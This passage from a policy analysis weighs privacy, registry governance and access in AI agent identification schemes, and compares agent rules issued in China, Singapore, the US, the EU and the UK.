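| A court or government with legal power over both | Little protection | Little protection beyond the legal process itself |
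| The agent's operator | No protection from what it already knows | No protection |

A detailed request can identify someone even without a name. Suppose an agent's message to an airline reveals that its principal lives in a town of 100,000 people, uses a wheelchair and wants to fly to a particular city on a particular day. If 1 in 100 residents uses a wheelchair and 1 in 1,000 wants that flight, the expected number who fit both descriptions is

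100,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1.

The calculation assumes the two facts are independent, but it shows how easily a few details can identify the person behind a pseudonym. The best protection is for the agent to disclose less. It could request a list of all flights that day and pick a suitable one itself, then mention the wheelchair only when booking.

Escrow can be safer if two organisations each hold half of the link, so that neither can identify anyone alone. If each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that hackers obtain both halves is only 0.01%. But if each also has a 1% chance of losing its half, the chance that the link becomes unusable is about 2%, compared with 1% for a single holder. A tenant seeking compensation might then have no one to sue, so stronger privacy can weaken accountability even when everyone behaves honestly.

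Neither measure protects people from a government that misuses its legal powers. A court that can order the escrow holder to name a fraudster can also order it to name a whistleblower. Requiring a judge's approval, notifying the person where possible and deleting old records that link agents to people would help, but only never creating those records gives complete protection. This is feasible for many acts, because the service can check that the agent has authority, or hold a deposit against damage, without anyone recording a name.

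The privacy objection is decisive against a single, permanent identifier that an agent must show everywhere. It is much weaker against identification for a property-tax appeal, where the office must know who the owner is anyway. A reasonable default would require no identity for reading public information, a pseudonym where the service needs to enforce a limit, and a name only where the law or the nature of the act requires one. Any link to a name could expire once the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

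### Who governs the registry

If important services accept only registered agents, the registry's decisions start to affect who can use those services effectively. The argument from legitimacy is:

1. An organisation that can refuse or remove an agent has power over the people who rely on it.
2. Such power should come with published rules, reasons for each decision and an independent appeal.
3. Most plans for agent registries specify the technology in more detail than these safeguards.
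4. Requiring registration now would therefore give someone power without adequate control.

The third premise fairly describes much of the work so far. Chaffer and colleagues deliberately leave open who would run their registries. Hadfield and colleagues' scheme could begin as a voluntary industry project, which makes it easier to start but doesn't establish who the industry would answer to. Warner's bill does better, because it names a public regulator and provides for review when platforms deny access.

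Even rare mistakes could affect many people. If a registry held agents for 10 million people and wrongly suspended 0.1% of them in a year, 10,000 people would lose their agents. If it removed an entire operator, every customer could lose access at once, including those who had done nothing wrong. Several kinds of decision need their own safeguards:

| Decision | Who might suffer | Possible safeguard |
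|---|---|---|
| Refusing to register an agent | A new competitor or a volunteer developer | Written reasons and an appeal outside the registry |
| Suspending an agent | A principal with urgent business | Suspension limited to dangerous acts, with review within days |
| Removing an operator | All its customers | Time to move to another operator, except in an emergency |
| Revealing a principal's name | Someone falsely accused | A court order and a chance to contest it |
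| Setting fees | Small operators and poor users | Fees limited to the cost of registration |

A mistaken suspension can do lasting harm if it isn't corrected quickly. Suppose the registry mistakenly suspends the homeowner's agent two days before the deadline for her tax appeal, and corrects the mistake three weeks later. The correction won't save her appeal unless the tax office accepts it late. Agents suspended for attacking other systems can't keep running while their owners contest the suspension, so the best compromise may be to block new actions but preserve deadlines for any already under way.

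The strongest reply to the argument is that companies already make these decisions. Amazon decides which agents to block, and Cloudflare decides which operators count as verified. A public registry with clear rules could be easier to challenge than either company. This is a good reason to build better institutions, but it doesn't justify making registration compulsory before they exist. People can avoid a bad private list by using services that ignore it, which may not be possible with a bad compulsory registry.

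### Developers without companies and people without papers

Volunteers who write open-source agents would struggle to follow rules designed for companies. A developer who publishes an agent for free doesn't know who runs it and can't keep records of what it does. The person running it on a laptop could register instead, but she may be unable to pay for an audit or judge whether the software is safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly argued that, under Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law, only well-resourced or reckless developers would accept the legal risk.

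Web Bot Auth is more accessible technically, since anyone with a domain and some skill can publish a key and sign requests. But websites identify a signer by the address of its keys, so if the homeowner signed from a domain only her household used, every site she visited could recognise her. A signature from Meta would not single her out this way, because it could belong to any Muse user. She would lose much of the privacy that running her own agent was supposed to provide.

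One solution is a non-profit organisation that signs requests for many self-hosted agents and handles complaints about them. It would have to limit or expel abusive users, or websites would soon block everyone who used it. Another solution is to exempt people who run their own agents from registration for low-risk acts. The exemption should depend on the act, not the software licence, since criminals can use open-source software too.

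If registering an agent requires a passport, people without official identity documents can't register, even though some of them could benefit greatly from help with complicated forms. A legal-aid charity or public library could register as the operator and vouch for the people it serves. This would admit some false identities, so an office might accept vouching for a housing complaint but ask for more evidence before paying a large sum.

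Cost could exclude people as well. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that duties of loyalty might push agent providers from advertising towards subscriptions. That would make agents more trustworthy for those who can pay, but could leave others with no agent or an unregistered one. Public libraries might offer free access, but they would need funding to do so.

Public services should also remain usable without an agent, and their checks for agents should not block assistive software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that a broad power to forbid browsing tools could cover screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people. A shop that blocks a screen reader loses a customer, but a tax office that does so may deprive a blind homeowner of her right to appeal, because no other office can change her valuation.

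## Rules adopted and proposed by governments

Most of the rules governments have written so far address the companies that build or run agents. Few cover the people or offices that agents contact, so a tax office, for example, will find little guidance on what it may ask of an unfamiliar agent.

China has written the most rules on AI agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, a policy document that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. Standards on agent identity followed in June, a draft standard on interaction between agents in July, and a notice about phones and other devices in November. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, publishes a guide for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, NIST is planning a project on agent identity. The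 European Union relies on its general AI law, the AI Act. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has asked for evidence.

| Instrument | Must agents be identified? | How is their authority limited? | Who attests to what? | Who answers? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Implementation Opinions (May) | No, but agencies will explore digital identities and registration | Three levels of decision, with the final say for the user | Outside testing and certification services are planned | Mostly left to other laws and to platforms' own rules | It directs policy and creates few duties by itself |
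| China: identity standards (June) | One code per agent | Access depends on credentials | A registration provider verifies the agent | No liability rule | Not yet |
| China: draft on interaction (July) | Recommends authentication | Recommends access control | Agents prove their identity | No liability rule | No |
| China: device notice (November) | Agents "should" carry a code | App developers declare whether agents may use their apps | Tests before a device goes on sale | The manufacturer, for keeping the device as tested | Yes for the tests, less clearly for the code |
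| Singapore: framework 1.5 (May) | Recommended | Minimal access, and human approval for serious acts | Mostly the company itself | The company and the people overseeing the agent | No |
| US: NIST concept paper (February) | Under study | Under study | Under study | Aims to link agents' acts to users | No |
| EU: AI Act | People must know they are dealing with AI | Human oversight of high-risk uses | Usually the provider, about its own system | Providers and deployers, for their own duties | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
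| UK: call for evidence (October) | Undecided | Existing data protection law | Undecided | The controller of the personal data | The call isn't, but the law behind it is |

### Whether China's rules are in force

The text of the Implementation Opinions gives no effective date and sets no fines. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the document "implementation guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a regulatory database, lists it as adopted on 8 May, with no date of entry into force. AlgeriaTech appears to be wrong in reporting that the Opinions took effect on 15 July 2026 and brought mandatory filing, testing and recall powers for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public safety.

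The mistake probably comes from a different rule, which covers AI companions and similar services. It took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, says the rule excludes work assistants and customer service unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An agent that files tax appeals would almost certainly fall outside it.

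The wording of the Opinions also suggests plans more than duties. Officials are to "explore" registration platforms and "support" mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. The firmest passage covers sensitive sectors, where the internet regulator and the relevant ministry will decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls, but only in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards. Legal duties could therefore apply to a hospital's agent, and a lawyer would look for them in the rules for hospitals. For office work and entertainment, the authorities intend to rely on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation.

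ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-regulatory pact on agents on 4 November under the leadership of a state research institute. The pact covers trust systems and user protection, among other things.

The July draft is also voluntary. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) describes it as a set of recommended safeguards against spoofed identities, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent's false statement spreads to others. Authentication helps with the first two but not much with the third, since an agent with a genuine identity can still pass on a false statement. Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as a "practice guide" and records that the consultation closed on 12 August.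 According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the same committee had already issued security guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents.

The identity standards are more likely to become compulsory. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies that follow Chinese standards, reports that China released seven guidance documents on 26 June and plans to make those on identity codes mandatory after pilot organisations have tried them.

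The November notice already has some legal force because it uses a licence that manufacturers need anyway. Phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed must pass checks on that agent during network-access tests in China. Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) says in its headline that every such device must carry an identity code. 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), from a Chinese business newspaper, quotes weaker wording. The tests are described with "must", but agents "should" have a code, and the standards cited for the code are still guidance. The Chinese word for "should" can express an obligation in official documents, so testing laboratories may treat the code as a requirement.

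### What the identity would reveal

China's scheme is a central registry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, allocates a code and issues credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

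Each code belongs to exactly one agent, but the ministry's explanation doesn't settle what counts as one agent, so the twenty copies of the homeowner's agent might need twenty codes or share one. It is also unclear whether a counterparty could use the code to find the principal. The registration platforms described in the Opinions would provide information about developers, deployment methods, interfaces and compliance certificates. This would help recall a faulty product, but the tax office would still not know whether the homeowner had asked for an appeal. China already links phone numbers to real names, so the authorities could probably identify her that way, but a shop or a neighbour with a complaint could not.

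IMDA recommends a different kind of identity, for use within a company. Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The company should tie this identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, keep it in a central catalogue, and record whether the agent is acting for itself or for a particular person. If a purchasing agent creates sub-agents, an investigator could trace them through their parent to a person only if the company had also tied the parent to one.

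IMDA notes in the framework that current systems have difficulty with agents that serve several people with different permissions, and with agents that create other agents. These arrangements are common, so a company that follows the advice carefully may still have to build part of the solution itself.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper, it asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session by one of its writers, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST next plans a demonstration at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence),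 says that NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and will take further comments as it releases material. The project is intended to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

The first phase covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Starting there is sensible because a company can control its own agents and the systems they use. But it postpones the tax office's problem of handling an agent from an unfamiliar company.

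NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the responses, acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder to deal with, especially when people share passwords with those agents. Standards bodies are in the early stages of developing credentials that link a consumer's agent to the consumer. The post concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

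### Limits on what agents may decide

The Chinese Opinions distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them. In the tax appeal, the homeowner might reserve the choice to appeal, authorise the 50-euro fee, and leave the search for comparable prices to the agent.

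The Opinions don't assign specific decisions to the three levels, and the difficult ones could plausibly fit more than one. Geopolitechs asks, for example, whether an agent may make payments, delete files or submit government forms. Having the final say is also of little use once an action can't be undone. The homeowner can use it before the agent files her appeal or while she can still withdraw it, but it can't make a tenant's bank details private again once the agent has published them.

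Singapore's advice is more specific, and a company can apply it to its own systems. IMDA recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need, and taking a tool away instead of instructing the agent not to use it. A user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the user has. The experiments on prompt injection show why these are good rules. IMDA also recommends that permissions generally be non-transferable. Applied strictly, this would forbid all delegation between agents and so encourage the credential sharing that the Decentralized Identity Foundation warns about.

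IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible acts, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Companies should then audit whether the approvals work, partly by monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. The records will show if someone approves 200 payments a day in two seconds each. A low rate of overruling is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may be inattentive or the agent may be good. Planting an occasional dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, would help to show which is true.

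A case study in the framework shows how one company decides where to put the checkpoints. Dayos, which sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with an audit every two weeks |
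| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, software releases | Nothing |

This is a much better use of reviewers than asking them to approve everything. But the first row shows that "reversible" can be misleading. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, and technically it is. However, if an impostor requests the reset, he may read files before anyone notices. The company can't undo that, and an audit two weeks later would come too late. The classification should consider what a mistake makes possible, as well as whether the setting can be changed back.

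NIST is also wary of constant approvals, and mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves an agent's plan in advance. This could work better, since Claude Code users seem to take more care over plans.

China's device notice adds a limit that the principal doesn't control. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), a report for the state news agency, says the government will push app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps. Winzheng adds that platforms distributing agents will have to respect those declarations. This protects developers whose apps can't cope with automated use, but it also lets a dominant app refuse every agent except its own. The AI AGENT Act, pending in the US Senate, would instead make large platforms admit registered agents. The two governments could agree on how to identify an agent and still disagree about whether an app has to admit it.

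### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. Three sets of duties can apply:

- **General-purpose models.** Developers have to document their models, and those with the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks.
- **Disclosure.** Providers of systems that interact directly with people have to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
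- **High-risk uses.** Systems for purposes such as hiring, or deciding who qualifies for public benefits, need logs, human oversight and, in most cases, an entry in an EU database.

AlgeriaTech reports that the 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, and autonomy alone doesn't make it high-risk. An agent that an employer uses to filter job applications is high-risk, but one that an applicant uses to write and send a hundred applications generally isn't. The homeowner's agent probably wouldn't be high-risk either. She also wouldn't have the duties of a *deployer*, the Act's term for a person or organisation using an AI system under its authority, because the term excludes people who use AI for personal,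 non-professional purposes.

The disclosure duty would help the tax office only sometimes. If the agent telephones an official, the official should learn that the caller is software, but still won't know who sent it. The duty probably doesn't apply when the agent submits a web form, because nobody at the office is interacting with it directly.

The EU database lists high-risk products and their providers, but it has no entry for each customer's instance or for what that customer authorised. The EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't give agents a standard way to prove their authority to third parties. An employer might comply fully and still have no way to prove to a job website that its hiring agent may sign a contract.

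### Who vouches and who pays

Governments mostly let companies assess their own systems. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system usually assesses it and signs a declaration that it complies, although some systems need an outside assessor. IMDA advises companies to test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards, but lets each company decide how much remaining risk to accept. Self-assessment is cheap and draws on people who know the product, but it involves a conflict of interest that outside certification is supposed to reduce.

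China's device tests involve an outside check and, unlike many certificates, cover changes made after testing. The manufacturer has to keep the device consistent with the tested version, and if there is a major change, it has to inform the ministry and repeat the tests. It also needs an expert-reviewed plan for updating devices that people already own. Utah would need something similar if Nolla replaced the model behind its acne prescriptions. The AI Act also requires a new assessment of high-risk systems after a substantial modification. Both rules depend on which changes regulators consider large enough to require a new review. If every new model counted, companies might delay security fixes to avoid the tests, but if almost none did, the original results would soon apply only to software no longer in use.

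AlgeriaTech reports that a new Illinois law will require outside safety audits of frontier AI developers with revenue above $500 million. These audits could find weaknesses that affect thousands of agents at once, but they wouldn't show which model a particular operator is using.

Hardly any government has yet taken up the idea of requiring independent evidence for the act itself. Of these instruments, the Chinese Opinions come closest, with a passage on using blockchain and similar technology to make agents' behaviour verifiable in important settings. A verifiable record could show that the homeowner's agent submitted a price of 300,000 euros, but someone would still have to check with the land registry whether the price was right.

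The instruments are even less specific about who pays. China's Opinions encourage platforms to define rights and responsibilities in their user agreements, which the platforms write themselves. They also propose voluntary credit ratings for agent companies, with penalties for false advertising or hiding defects. A bad rating could drive customers away, but it wouldn't compensate anyone. IMDA states that organisations remain accountable for their agents, but its framework is voluntary, so a tenant suing over stolen money would have to rely on other law. In the EU, too, compensation depends mainly on other rules, such as the product liability directive.

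In Britain, the ICO's planned statutory code could fairly soon settle who counts as the controller when an agent's task passes through several companies. Suppose the homeowner's operator hires a second firm to compare house prices, and that firm's agent leaks the tenant's details. If the code made the first operator responsible for everything down the chain, the tenant would know whom to approach, and the operator would have a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. If each firm were responsible only for its own part, she might first have to find out which one leaked the data. A code can't change the statute, but courts must take it into account where it is relevant. It also can't cover losses that involve no personal data, such as those from an agent buying the wrong printer cartridges.

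### An agent registered abroad

No instrument yet explains how one country should treat an agent identity issued in another. Suppose an agent on a Chinese phone reserves forty rooms at a hotel in Lisbon and never cancels them. The hotel has the agent's identity code, but to make use of it the hotel needs:

1. software that can read the code and check the signature
2. a reason to trust the checks that the Chinese registration provider made
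3. a way to find out whether the provider has suspended the code
4. the principal's name, and a court that can make the principal pay.

The first is an engineering problem, and standards bodies might solve it. A Chinese official quoted by SESEC says there is still no international consensus on agent identity. SESEC expects China to develop its protocols at home and then propose them to international organisations such as ISO. The IETF's drafts on agent identity are unfinished. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could split the internet, but notes that Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association that works on shared standards for agents.

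A common format would leave the other three problems to governments. The EU's rules on electronic IDs for people are a precedent. Since 2018, public services in the EU that require electronic identification have had to accept approved IDs from other member states. This works because the states agreed on levels of assurance and broadly respect one another's courts and privacy laws. Extending it to countries that don't trust each other would be much harder.

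Requiring countries to name the principal behind an agent is also dangerous. If China had to name the principal behind the hotel bookings, its government might expect the same in return when an agent registered in Europe posted criticism of a Chinese official. A workable agreement would let countries accept each other's identity codes without having to grant every request for a name. For example, they could limit disclosure to commercial claims and let a court in the country that issued the code decide. Hotels could ask for a deposit instead of waiting for such a treaty.

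Some companies avoid the problem by keeping agents apart. MSD, a drug company and another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents from outside software suppliers to those suppliers' own products. This reduces the risk from untested interactions, but it also makes agents less useful, since a task like the homeowner's requires an agent to deal with a tax office, a land registry and a payment company.

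### Evidence of effect

There is no good evidence yet that any of these instruments has reduced fraud, flooding or harm from agents. Most are too new, and the EU's most demanding duties haven't started. The available numbers measure activity. 0dev's *China Releases First National Standards for AI Agent Interoperability and Identity*, on an anonymous website, reports that China has issued over 2,000 identity codes. Even if that is right, it is far fewer than the more than 10 million people who have set up a Muse agent. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, which is evidence of interest. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system, but the case study gives no error rate for the agent or for the people who did the work before.

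China may be the first country able to produce better evidence, because it plans to test identity codes with pilot organisations before making them compulsory. A useful trial would compare similar organisations with and without the codes, and measure fraud losses, the time needed to trace an incident, and how many legitimate users are turned away. It would also have to count agents that get in without a code. Otherwise a fall in recorded incidents might only mean that the worst agents had stopped identifying themselves.

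The Chinese government, which is running that trial, has a stake in the result. It wants more than 70% adoption of agents, new kinds of devices and similar applications by 2027, according to an official quoted by Geopolitechs. That target could lead it to keep registration cheap and quick, which would help small developers, or to declare the pilots a success before anyone has checked whether they worked.
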